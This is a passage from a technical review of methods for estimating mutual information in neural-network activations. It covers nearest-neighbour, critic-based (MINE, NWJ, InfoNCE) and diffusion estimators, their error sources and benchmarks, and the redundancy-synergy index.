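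Activations can also repeat. A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for many inputs, so its activations are a mixture of a discrete value and a continuous range. If k or more other examples coincide with a given one, the distance to the kth neighbour is zero. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding tiny noise, of the order of 10⁻¹⁰. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, handle the ties directly. Their estimator looks for the kth neighbour in the joint space, and if the distance is zero it replaces k by the number of examples that coincide. It then counts the examples at most that far away in Z and in S, and averages

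ψ(k̃) + ln N − ln(n_Z + 1) − ln(n_S + 1),

where k̃ is the adjusted k. For purely discrete data this amounts to counting, and for purely continuous data it amounts to the method of Kraskov and colleagues. Gao and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value under mild conditions, provided that k grows with the sample but much more slowly. In their simulations it did better than adding noise or binning.

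This estimator also needs a distance between labels when the label is discrete. Parse depth has a natural distance, since depth 4 is closer to depth 5 than to depth 9, but classes such as noun and verb have none. If the numeric codes assigned to these classes are close together compared with the spacing of the activations, the labels will not affect which neighbours are found. For one-dimensional activations and a large enough sample, the nearest joint neighbours all share a label, and the method agrees with Ross's.

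*Exploring data utilisation in neural networks* (Haasbroek, 2022) develops a similar estimator for mixtures and uses it to estimate the mutual information between single units of ReLU networks and the class label. Haasbroek calls this quantity "node-class redundancy", but it does not mean that several units carry the same information. Kraskov and colleagues likewise use "redundancies" for the total dependence among three or more variables, with no target involved.

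### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

A researcher can estimate mutual information without estimating densities by training a neural network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of Z and S from shuffled ones. The better the critic can do this, the more information Z and S must share. The critic assigns each pair a number T(z,s), and the Donsker-Varadhan bound converts these numbers into the estimate.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a short proof. Take any bounded T and use it to reweight the distribution of shuffled pairs:

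r(z,s) = p(z) p(s) e^T(z,s) / E_shuffled[e^T].

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying and dividing by r inside the logarithm in the definition of mutual information gives two terms:

I(Z;S) = E_joint[ ln r(z,s)/(p(z)p(s)) ] + E_joint[ ln p(z,s)/r(z,s) ].

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative. Dropping it and substituting the definition of r gives

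I(Z;S) ≥ E_joint[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T].

The two sides are equal when r is the true joint distribution, which happens when T is ln [p(z,s) / (p(z)p(s))] plus any constant.

The noisy unit that copies a fair bit and flips it 10% of the time has 0.37 nats of mutual information with that bit. The ideal critic T returns ln 1.8 = 0.59 when Z and S agree and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when they differ. Real pairs agree 90% of the time, so the first term of the bound is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37. Shuffled pairs agree half the time, so the average of e^T is (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, and its logarithm is 0. The bound therefore equals the mutual information. A cruder critic that returns 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement gives a looser bound of 0.9 − ln[(e + 1)/2] = 0.28 nats.

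The probe bound is a special case of the critic bound. If a probe predicts S with probabilities q(s|z), we can use T = ln [q(s|z)/p(s)] as the critic. The average of e^T over shuffled pairs is then 1, because the probe's probabilities add up to 1 for every z. The bound therefore reduces to H(S) minus the probe's cross-entropy. For a discrete target with few values, this means a critic has little advantage over a good probe. Critics are more useful when S is continuous or has too many values for a probe to assign each one a probability.

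### Training the critic with MINE

Mutual Information Neural Estimation, or MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches for the best critic by gradient ascent. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of B real pairs (zᵢ, sᵢ).
2. Make shuffled pairs by permuting the targets within the batch, or by drawing them from another batch.
3. Run the critic on both sets and compute (1/B) Σ T(real pair) − ln [(1/B) Σ e^T(shuffled pair)].
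4. Change the critic's weights in the direction that increases this value.

The researcher repeats these steps until the value stops rising on pairs the critic has not trained on, then reports the value for those pairs. The network that produced the activations stays frozen throughout.

In step 4, the gradient of the logarithm is E_shuffled[e^T ∇T] / E_shuffled[e^T]. Estimating it with a ratio of two small-batch averages introduces bias. MINE reduces this bias by replacing the denominator with a running average over many batches.

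The Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for averages over the full distribution, but an estimate from a finite sample can violate it for two reasons. First, the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of a sample average is on average lower than the logarithm of the true average. Subtracting it makes the estimate slightly too high on average for a fixed critic, even on fresh pairs. Second, if all N activation vectors in the training set are different, a flexible critic can memorise which target belongs to each. If the researcher compares the N real pairs with all N² combinations of vector and target, the highest possible estimate is H(S) for a discrete target and ln N for a continuous one with no repeats. An estimate from the training pairs can therefore approach these values however little information the layer holds about the target.

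### The NWJ bound

The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm of an average. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1. Applying this to the last term of the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives

I(Z;S) ≥ E_joint[T] − E_shuffled[e^T] + 1.

Both terms are now plain averages, so batch estimates of the bound and its gradient are unbiased for a fixed critic. However, the bound is never tighter than Donsker–Varadhan for the same critic. It also changes if we add a constant to the critic's outputs, so the critic has to learn the right constant as well as the right differences between outputs. For example, adding ln 5 to both outputs of the ideal critic for the noisy unit leaves the Donsker–Varadhan bound at 0.37 nats but lowers the NWJ bound from 0.37 to −2.02.

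### InfoNCE

InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. The critic sees one activation vector and K candidate targets. One candidate is the vector's real partner, in a random position, and the others come from other examples. The critic scores each candidate, and normalising e^T over the K candidates gives a probability for each. The bound is

I(Z;S) ≥ E[ ln ( e^T(z, real partner) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(z, sⱼ) ) ) ].

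The right-hand side is ln K minus the cross-entropy of the critic's choice. The position of the real partner has entropy ln K, so this difference is a probe bound on the information that the vector and the candidates together give about the position. The candidates alone give no information about the position, so all of this information must come from the relation between the vector and its partner, and it cannot exceed I(Z;S).

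The sum in the denominator also includes the real partner, so the fraction is at most K and the estimate is at most ln K. With 128 candidates, this maximum is 4.85 nats. It holds for every critic and every batch, which makes InfoNCE more stable than the previous two bounds.

For a discrete target, the bound can fall below the true mutual information even when the true value is no more than ln K, because several candidates may have the same label. If a layer completely determines which of ten equally frequent classes an input belongs to, the true value is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. With ten candidates, the bound averages only 1.77 nats even with a perfect critic, because the critic can't distinguish the real partner from another example of the same class. With 128 candidates, it averages 2.27 nats. K should therefore be much larger than the number of classes.

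### Difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos proposed giving up the lower bound and estimating two entropies separately. Any probability model has a cross-entropy at least as high as the true entropy, so they fit a model q(s) to the targets alone and a model q(s|z) to the targets given the activations. They make both cross-entropies as low as possible and subtract:

Î = E[−ln q(S)] − E[−ln q(S|Z)].

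Each cross-entropy is an average of ordinary losses, with no exponential for rare pairs to dominate, so a sample can estimate it accurately even when the entropy is large. But the difference bounds the mutual information on neither side. Writing D(S) and D(S|Z) for the amounts by which the two cross-entropies exceed the true entropies, we have

Î = I(Z;S) + D(S) − D(S|Z).

The estimate is too high if the model of S alone is worse than the conditional model, and too low if the conditional model is worse. For the noisy unit, suppose q(s) wrongly gives the two values probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the conditional model is perfect. The estimate is then 1.13 − 0.47 = 0.66 bits, above the true 0.53. If q(s) is correct but the conditional model is as overconfident as the probe that gave probability 0.99, the estimate is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits. The estimate can also be negative. McAllester and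 Stratos obtained −2.64 bits for English and German sentences they had paired at random, where the true value is zero.

For a class label, the frequencies in a large dataset give H(S) almost exactly, so D(S) is close to zero and the method reduces to the probe bound. The choice of direction matters more for a continuous target, or when researchers model the activations instead, using h(Z) − h(Z|S). They then need a model that assigns a density to vectors, such as a normalising flow. This is an invertible network f that maps activations to a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, with density g. The density of z is g(f(z)) times the absolute value of the determinant of the derivative of f at z. This requires the activations to have a density, which they don't if a ReLU unit is often exactly zero.

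### Compressing the layer first

Most of these methods work better with a few dimensions than with hundreds. A newer approach therefore trains an encoder C to compress the activations, then applies an estimator such as nearest neighbours to the compressed version. This approach relies on the data-processing inequality, I(C(Z);S) ≤ I(Z;S), which McAllester and Stratos note is already used by several methods of representation learning. If the encoder discards something relevant, its output contains less information about S than the activations do, and the estimator adds its own error, which can go in either direction.

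Activations can be compressed without losing information about the class. For M classes, the true class probabilities given z contain all the information in z about the class, and because they add up to 1, M − 1 numbers are enough to specify them. A well-trained probe approximates these probabilities, so its output is a natural compressed version of the layer. The probe need not be well calibrated. The overconfident probe that gave probability 0.9999 to the value it read had a cross-entropy bound of −0.33 bits, but its output still differs between a reading of 0 and a reading of 1, so counting the outputs against the targets recovers the full 0.53 bits. The researcher should train the encoder on one set of examples and estimate the information on another, because an encoder can memorise labels just as a critic can.

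### Removing noise with diffusion models

Another newer family of estimators uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data and are best known for generating images. Add Gaussian noise to the activations to obtain Y = √γ Z + noise, where a larger γ means a clearer signal. Train one network to reconstruct Z from Y, and another to reconstruct it from Y and S. If S is related to Z, knowing S helps. For the best possible reconstructions, the reduction in squared error, added up over all noise levels, gives the mutual information in nats:

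I(Z;S) = ½ ∫₀^∞ [ error without S − error with S ] dγ.

This follows from two facts. First, for Gaussian noise, I(Z;Y) is half the integral of the reconstruction error over signal strengths from zero to γ. Second, because Y depends on S only through Z, the chain rule gives I(Z;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(Z;Y|S). Subtracting I(Z;Y|S) from I(Z;Y) therefore leaves I(S;Y), which approaches I(S;Z) as γ grows because Y determines Z completely in the limit.

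The networks don't have to compute a density or the average of an exponential. However, the estimate is a difference between two errors, and imperfect training makes both of them too large, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. The researcher also has to stop at some finite γ, which leaves out any information that can be detected only at very low noise.

| Method | Kind of target | Usual direction of error | Main settings |
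|---|---|---|---|
| Binning and counting | Discrete, or continuous with bins | Too low with wide bins, too high with few examples per cell | Number, width and range of bins |
| Counting in a quantised network | Discrete | None on a complete population, usually too high on a small sample | Levels per unit, fixed before training |
| Nearest neighbours (Kraskov and colleagues) | Continuous | Too low when the dependence is very strong | k, scale of the variables |
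| Nearest neighbours (Ross) | Discrete | Either, with more blurring of detail as k grows | k, distance between activations |
| Nearest neighbours (Gao and colleagues) | Discrete, continuous or mixed | Either | k, distance between labels |
| Donsker–Varadhan and MINE | Either | Too low with a weak critic, too high with memorisation or few shuffled pairs | Critic, batch size, when to stop training |
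| NWJ | Either | Too low on average on fresh pairs | Critic, batch size |
| InfoNCE | Either | Too low, and never above ln K | Critic, number of candidates K |
| Difference of entropies | Either | Either | The two probability models |
| Compression before estimation | Either | Too low if the encoder loses information, plus the second estimator's error | Encoder, size of its output, second estimator |
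| Diffusion models | Either | Either | Denoising networks, range of noise levels |

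## How large the estimation errors are and what they depend on

An estimate of mutual information can miss the true value by 0.01 nats or by 100 nats. The error depends on the true value, the number of examples, and settings that seem minor.

### A limit on what a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a procedure takes N examples and returns a number B. Suppose also that B is at most the true mutual information for at least 99% of samples, whatever distribution the examples come from. Statisticians call such a number a distribution-free high-confidence lower bound. The theorem states that if N is at least 50, then for any distribution at least 96% of samples give

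B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

With 10,000 examples the limit is 23.4 nats, and with a million it is 32.6. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ examples.

The proof relies on rare events that the sample misses. The chance that N examples do not include an event of probability 1/N is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37% for large N. Such an event can greatly change the Donsker–Varadhan bound, because the bound contains an average of e^T over shuffled pairs, where T is the critic's score. Suppose the scores range from 0 to F, and in our sample every real pair scores F and every shuffled pair scores 0. The estimate is then F. But we cannot rule out that a shuffled pair has a 1/N chance of scoring F. If so, the true average of e^T is at least e^F/N, and the true value of the bound is at most F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N. So we can't safely claim more than ln N, however high F is.

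McAllester and Stratos derive a limit for every method by first considering estimates of entropy. They start with a discrete variable that has a huge number of possible values, then construct a second that keeps the probabilities of the most common values but spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of others. A sample of N will almost never contain the same rare value twice, so the two variables produce the same pattern of repeats, which is the only information a sample contains about entropy. With the constants needed for 96% confidence, the second variable has about 68N² values, so its entropy is at most 2 ln N + 4.2 nats. A procedure that reliably avoids overestimating this entropy can't report more than that for the first variable either, because samples from the two look the same. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so the limit applies to it too.

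This contradicts a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues, who claimed that MINE needs only a polynomial number of samples for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, given the range of the quantity being averaged. The proof used the range of T, but the quantity being averaged is e^T. If T runs from 0 to 10, e^T runs from 1 to about 22,000. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the range of T.

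The limit matters for targets that carry a lot of information, such as whole images. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) points out that the information one video frame gives about the next grows with the number of objects in the scene. The limit hardly matters for a label with a few classes. A label with ten equally frequent classes has an entropy of 2.30 nats, well below the limit of 12.8 nats for only 50 examples.

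For a label, a probe can give a useful guarantee. McAllester and Stratos note that if the loss on a single example never exceeds F, then with probability 1 − δ the average loss on N fresh examples is within F √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its true value. With 10,000 examples, a maximum loss of 5 nats and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.07 nats. The probe may also predict less well than the best possible predictor, but that can only make the estimate of the information too low.

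### A test with known answers

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed, so an estimate without a guarantee could still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested this on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors. Each coordinate of one vector had correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of the other, so the true mutual information was −64 ln(1 − ρ²). They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. They chose the learning rate, network size and other settings that brought the final estimate closest to the true value, which would be impossible with real activations. The table gives the results in nats. The InfoNCE column shows results for contrastive predictive coding, a representation-learning method that uses the InfoNCE bound.

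| True value | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE's estimate levels off at its upper limit of ln 128, or 4.85 nats. MINE's estimate is about half the true value in the middle row and a third in the last. Even in the first row, where the true value is below ln 128, it is 38% too low. McAllester and Stratos add that the Donsker–Varadhan, MINE and NWJ estimates were highly unstable at high values, so the larger figures are not typical of these methods.

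The difference of entropies did far better, but it had an advantage here because its two probability models were Gaussian, like the data. A version with logistic models, which have the wrong shape, gave nearly identical results. Still, the test data were smooth and simple, and the activations of a real layer could be much harder to model.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, explain the instability. Let r = e^T be the output of an ideal critic, so that r averages 1 over shuffled pairs. The variance of r over shuffled pairs is the average of r² minus 1. This equals the average of r over real pairs minus 1, because r is the ratio of the two distributions. Since the average of ln r over real pairs is the mutual information I, the average of r is at least e^I. With n shuffled pairs, we get

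variance of the average ≥ (e^I − 1)/n.

If a layer fully determines which of ten equally frequent classes an input belongs to, e^I is 10, and the average over a batch of 128 shuffled pairs has a standard deviation of 0.27 around its true value of 1. At 10 nats, the standard deviation is at least 13. This variance passes directly into the NWJ estimate, and into the MINE estimate once n is large. Averaging over many batches solves the problem for a class label, but at 10 nats even 10,000 shuffled pairs leave a standard deviation of about 1.5.

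### Estimates that are too high

The errors so far mostly make estimates too low. Counting has the opposite error when the data are limited. The share of examples in a state with probability p varies from sample to sample with variance p(1 − p)/N, and the second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p. On average, this state's contribution to the entropy therefore comes out too low by about (1 − p)/(2N). Summing over K states gives a shortfall of (K − 1)/(2N). Mutual information is H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z,S), and the joint entropy has the most states and so the largest shortfall. If Z has K_Z states, S has K_S, and every combination is possible, the three shortfalls combine to make the estimate too high by about

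(K_Z − 1)(K_S − 1)/(2N) nats.

With 10,000 examples, ten classes and 30 bins per unit, the estimate for one unit is too high by 0.013 nats, which is negligible. Two units together have 900 cells, and the error is about 0.40 nats. For three units the formula gives an error of 12 nats, which is impossible because the label's entropy is only 2.30 nats. The formula fails here because it requires many more examples than combinations of cell and label. The bias grows with the number of units, so it is larger for a whole layer than for its parts.

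A critic that memorises its training pairs also gives estimates that are too high on those pairs. The maximum of ln N for a continuous target applies when the researcher compares the real pairs with all combinations of vector and target. If a single shuffle instead gives every activation vector another example's target, no shuffled pair is also a real pair, so the critic can score F on the real pairs and 0 on the shuffled ones. The estimate is then F, which keeps rising as training continues, even if Z and S are independent. With ten equally frequent classes, about a tenth of the shuffled pairs have the correct class by chance. These are identical to real pairs, so they also score F, and the estimate levels off at F − ln(e^F/10) = ln 10, the entropy of the label. Scoring the critic on pairs it was not trained on removes this error.

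### The dispute over binning

With a complete population there is no sampling error, but the choice of bins can still determine the result. In the best-known case, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained tanh networks to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes, with layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2, and measured the information in each layer during training using 30 bins per unit. They reported that the layers quickly gained information about the class, then spent most of the training losing information about the input. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and believed it was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

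Andrew Saxe and co-authors objected in a 2018 conference paper, which they updated in 2019 (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*). They reproduced the compression using the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, divided the activations into 100 bins, and found that the hidden layers' information about the input rose without falling.

They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight w and applies tanh. The true mutual information is infinite for every nonzero w, but with 30 bins the estimate depends on w. At w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins, and the estimate is about 4.9 bits. At w = 100, almost 99% of the outputs fall in the two end bins, near −1 and 1, and the estimate is about 1.2 bits. Weights tend to grow during training, so a tanh layer appears to lose information.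 A ReLU unit outputs zero for half of the inputs, but its other outputs spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate rises.

Saxe and colleagues obtained similar patterns with kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimators. A more accurate estimator would not have shown whether the networks compress information about the input, because any finite value depended on bins or noise that were not part of the network. They also built linear networks that compute the same function but have different amounts of information about the input once noise is assumed. They saw comparable compression when they trained on all the examples at once, without the randomness of small batches. Some of their networks generalised well without compressing.

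In the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, information about the input fell during training when activations for inputs of the same class clustered together. This fits their explanation that the original curves reflected clustering.

Whether compression in the strict sense occurs is still an open question for networks in which noise or rounding is part of the computation, and results vary. Lorenzen and colleagues studied networks that round each activation to one of 256 levels. They found compression in the output layer, but among tanh hidden layers only in the last. It is also unclear whether compression helps a network generalise, and Saxe and colleagues found evidence against a simple causal link.

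The dispute was mainly about how much information activations carry about the input. But a binned estimate of their information about a target such as parse depth can also change just because the activations spread out or bunch together relative to the bins.

### Critic size, seed and shuffling

The size of the critic network seems to affect the error less than we might expect. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, varied the critic's width from 16 to 128 units on one-dimensional data. Across these widths, MINE's average error was between 1.36 and 1.51 nats with 10,000 examples, and between 1.90 and 2.50 nats with 100. InfoNCE's error fell more with the extra data, from about 3 nats to about 1.1. These averages include cases with high mutual information, so the errors for a class label would be smaller.

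The random seed, which sets the critic's initial weights and the order of the training batches, can matter more. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, measured its effect on ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Their target was the effect that mutations at chosen sites, alone or in combination, had on a protein's measured fitness. At the last layer, MINE's estimates averaged between 0.66 and 1.00 nats, depending on how many sites were involved. The researchers repeated the measurement in several ways:

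| What changed | Typical change in the estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Critic's seed | 0.07 to 0.15 (standard deviation) |
| Whole run repeated with the same seeds | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| Shuffling of the test pairs, same trained critic | 0.30 to 0.35 |

The way the shuffled pairs were made changed the estimates most. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues made them by shifting the list of targets along, the estimates were about 70% of those from two other shuffling methods. The gap was similar for two modified versions of MINE.

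In one case, the same code, data and seed gave −0.064 nats in one run and 0.623 in another. The researchers reran the case on two machines with different graphics processors. One reproduced the first result to every recorded digit, and the other reproduced the second. The machines also differed in other ways, so the graphics processor may not be the cause. Still, this single case shows that publishing the seed may not be enough to make a result reproducible.

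Errors of this size can make comparisons between estimates unreliable. An earlier study by the same group suggested that ESM-2 loses information about combinations of three or four mutations faster than about simpler effects. The difference was −0.107 in the first run and −0.017 in the second, and its sign changed with the shuffling. Part of the problem was that the measure used the highest estimate across all layers, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high even if each one is unbiased.

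Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend at least three independent repetitions and two ways of shuffling before claiming a difference. They also recommend running the estimator on pairs with no real relationship, to see how far from zero its estimates are. For comparison, they fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression with an exact solution. It gives identical results every time, though it detects only linear dependence.

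### Dimension and scale

An estimate can be stable across seeds and still be wrong. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues hid a one-dimensional signal in random noise with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, the sizes of the activation vectors in two other protein models, and trained critics on 7,352 examples. The true mutual information was 0.59 nats at the strongest setting, too low for the ln N limit to matter. MINE and its two modified versions gave consistent results across seeds and ranked strong and weak signals correctly, but their estimates were much lower than the true values.

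When the researchers gave the critic the direction that contained the signal, it recovered 98.7% of the information in 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% in 5,120. Giving it the direction also reduced its input to one dimension, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of finding the signal from the difficulty of handling a long input.

Another problem is that rescaling a unit often changes the estimate. Suppose one unit of a layer is informative and another is pure noise, and we multiply the noisy one by 1,000. The nearest neighbours of each example then depend almost entirely on the noise, and a nearest-neighbour estimate drops towards zero. Giving every unit the same variance solves this problem, but it doesn't correct for differences in the shape of the distribution.

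Foresti and colleagues tested a diffusion-based estimator on 64-dimensional Gaussian data with 128 nats of mutual information, and its estimate was about 100. They then transformed each coordinate to be uniformly distributed, which doesn't change the mutual information, but the estimate fell to about 50. Song and Ermon saw a similar effect when they cubed one of two Gaussian variables. An estimator based on normalising flows was the best of those they compared on the original data but did poorly on the cubed data.

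### Self-consistency tests

For real activations nobody knows the true value, so researchers can't measure the error directly. They can, however, check whether the estimates obey rules that the true values must obey. Song and Ermon proposed three such tests:

1. **Independence.** The estimate should be zero if the two variables are independent.
2. **Data processing.** Computing something from a variable should never increase the estimate, and adding the result to the original variable should leave it unchanged.
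3. **Additivity.** Two independent copies of a pair of variables should give twice the estimate of one.

They ran the tests on two small-image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals). In the first test, one variable was an image and the other was its top few rows. The second test used two copies of the same image and added a smaller set of rows, which adds no information. The third used two unrelated images. They compared InfoNCE, MINE, a generative method that models the probability of the images, and their own estimator, SMILE. SMILE is a version of MINE that limits how large or small e^T can be in the average over shuffled pairs. This reduces the variance, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, even with unlimited data.

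All three critic methods passed the independence test, but the generative method did not. In the data-processing test, InfoNCE and SMILE did well on both collections, while MINE did poorly on the digits and the generative method did poorly on CIFAR-10. The critic methods failed the additivity test unless the second variable contained very few rows. With more rows, two independent images gave about the same estimate as one, so the ratio was near 1 instead of 2. The generative method's ratio was close to 2 throughout.

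*DEMI* (2020) repeated the tests on MNIST with a new estimator. InfoNCE tracked the number of rows best overall, and SMILE's estimates varied widely between runs when it had no limit on e^T.

Additivity is especially relevant to redundancy, because a method that gives the same value for two independent parts together as for one alone would make them look redundant. However, these tests used whole images, which share far more information with their own top rows than a layer can hold about a class label. Passing all three tests also wouldn't prove an estimator accurate, because one that always gave exactly half the true value would pass them.

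### Recent benchmarks

Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators of three kinds (nearest-neighbour methods, critics and diffusion models) and found that none was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics in low dimensions, especially when there was a lot of information, and needed much less computation. The method of Kraskov and colleagues did best with k = 1, although they recommend 2 to 4. Diffusion models worked best with high dimensions and large amounts of information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate without it.

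The estimates from all the methods levelled off when the true value was high, even on Gaussian data. Foresti and colleagues attribute part of this to rounding. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats, and that correlation is barely distinguishable from 1 in the number format that neural networks commonly use.

Their most relevant test for this subject paired images that had only their class in common, so the true mutual information was the entropy of the class, up to 2.3 nats. For CIFAR-10, they first passed the images through a trained network and used its output vectors, called embeddings. The table shows the errors in nats when the true value was 2.3.

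| Data | Dimensions | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 embeddings | 16 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 embeddings | 512 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MNIST pixels | 784 | 0.40 | 1.36 | Too slow to finish |

On the 16-dimensional embeddings, the method of Kraskov and colleagues was off by at most 0.01 nats. Another nearest-neighbour method had an error equal to the true value at every level, as if it always returned zero. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, the critics failed completely. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which might be expected to learn the compression during training.

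The small errors on embeddings are encouraging for measurements on hidden layers, but the size of the errors probably depends on how clearly the embeddings separate the classes. A middle layer may represent parse depth much less directly. In the protein experiment, critics missed much of the information even though there was less of it to find than in this experiment. The vectors there were about ten times as long.

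*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested estimators on Gaussian data, MNIST images and language-model activations (BERT embeddings of film reviews), with true values from 2 to 10 bits. The batch size was 64, so ordinary InfoNCE estimates could not exceed 6 bits. A modified version called InfoNCE-anchor came closest to the true values on all three kinds of data. The paper introduced this version, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. A simpler related estimator did about as well on the Gaussian data but worse on images and text, so a good result on Gaussian data may not carry over to activations.

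*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) similarly criticizes the field for testing neural estimators mostly on synthetic data with about ten dimensions, which is roughly where many older methods begin to fail. It argues that neural estimators have limited practical value unless they clearly outperform simpler methods at 100 dimensions or more.

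## What it means when the parts' information adds up to more than the whole's

Estimation error can create or hide a difference between the information in a layer and the sum of the information in its parts. Suppose instead that we know every mutual information exactly, and that a layer Z has two parts, Z1 and Z2, whose separate information about the target S adds up to more than the information in Z. This excess supports a weaker conclusion than that the layer stores something about S twice, and it also depends on how we divided the layer.

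### The excess

As before, the excess is the sum of the parts minus the whole:

R = I(Z1;S) + I(Z2;S) − I(Z;S).

If R is positive, the information is sub-additive. By the chain rule, I(Z;S) equals I(Z1;S) + I(Z2;S|Z1), and substituting this gives

R = I(Z2;S) − I(Z2;S|Z1).

R is the amount by which observing Z1 first reduces the information about S that we gain from Z2. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so R cannot exceed I(Z2;S). By symmetry, R cannot exceed I(Z1;S) either, so it is at most the smaller of the two. It reaches that limit when the less informative part adds no information about S beyond what the other provides.

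We can also write R in terms of the relationship between the parts. Expanding the information that Z2 gives about Z1 and S together, in both orders, gives

I(Z2;S) + I(Z1;Z2|S) = I(Z1;Z2) + I(Z2;S|Z1),

and moving two terms across gives

R = I(Z1;Z2) − I(Z1;Z2|S).

This compares how strongly the parts are related overall with how strongly they are related among examples that have the same target value. R is positive if the target accounts for some of the relationship. (In an ordinary continuous network both terms can be infinite, because both parts are computed from the same input. The definition of R still works there if the target is discrete.)

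### The redundancy-synergy index

Neuroscientists introduced this measure to find out whether nerve cells cooperate. *Synergy and redundancy among brain cells of behaving monkeys* (Gat and Tishby, 1998) defined a "synergy value" that is positive if cells provide more information jointly than independently and negative if they provide less. *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* (Brenner, Strong and colleagues, 2000) applied the same difference to pairs of spikes from a single motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly, and derived the identity above with the opposite sign. Spikes a few milliseconds apart were synergistic by up to about 130%, while those somewhat further apart were redundant by 10 to 20%.

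In *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway* (2001), Chechik, Globerson and colleagues extended the measure from pairs to groups of any size and called it the redundancy-synergy index. The formula for two parts is older than its use in neuroscience. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) points out that it equals interaction information, which W. McGill described in 1954.

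The sign convention varies between publications. The neuroscience papers and *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) subtract the sum from the whole, so their positive values mean synergy. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2018) uses the same sign convention as R and calls the result a redundancy-synergy trade-off.

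Chechik and colleagues compared how 16 midbrain cells and 19 auditory cortex cells in anaesthetised cats responded to bird calls. The midbrain cells each carried more information but were more redundant, while the cortical cells' information added up almost linearly. The researchers had not recorded the cells simultaneously, so they had to assume that the cells were independent once the sound was known. Under that assumption I(Z1;Z2|S) is zero and R cannot be negative, so the study could compare degrees of redundancy but could not have detected synergy.

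Researchers who study an artificial network can record all its units at once, so they do not need this assumption. It would also usually be false, because the activations of two units that respond to the same details of an image are related even among images of the same digit.

Chechik and colleagues made one correction that R itself lacks. When they calculated what independent neurons would provide, they allowed for saturation, because no group of cells can carry more information than the entropy of the stimulus. For a layer, the same limit gives

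R ≥ I(Z1;S) + I(Z2;S) − H(S).

For ten equally frequent digits, H(S) is 3.32 bits. If each half of a layer carries 3 bits about the digit, the redundancy R is at least 2.68 bits, however the network represents digits. Any two parts that both predict the target well have a large positive excess, so finding a large excess adds little to knowing that both parts predict well.

### Different codes with the same excess

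The table shows R, in bits, for five small layers. A, B and C are independent fair bits, and "B xor C" is 1 if B and C differ and 0 otherwise.

| Target S | Z1 | Z2 | I(Z1;S) | I(Z2;S) | I(Z;S) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B xor C | B | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A | A with 10% errors | A with other, independent 10% errors | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| A and B | A | B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
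| A and (B xor C) | A and B | A and C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows are the extreme cases for a one-bit target. The second of two copies adds nothing to the first, while the two parts of an exclusive-or carry information about the target only when taken together.

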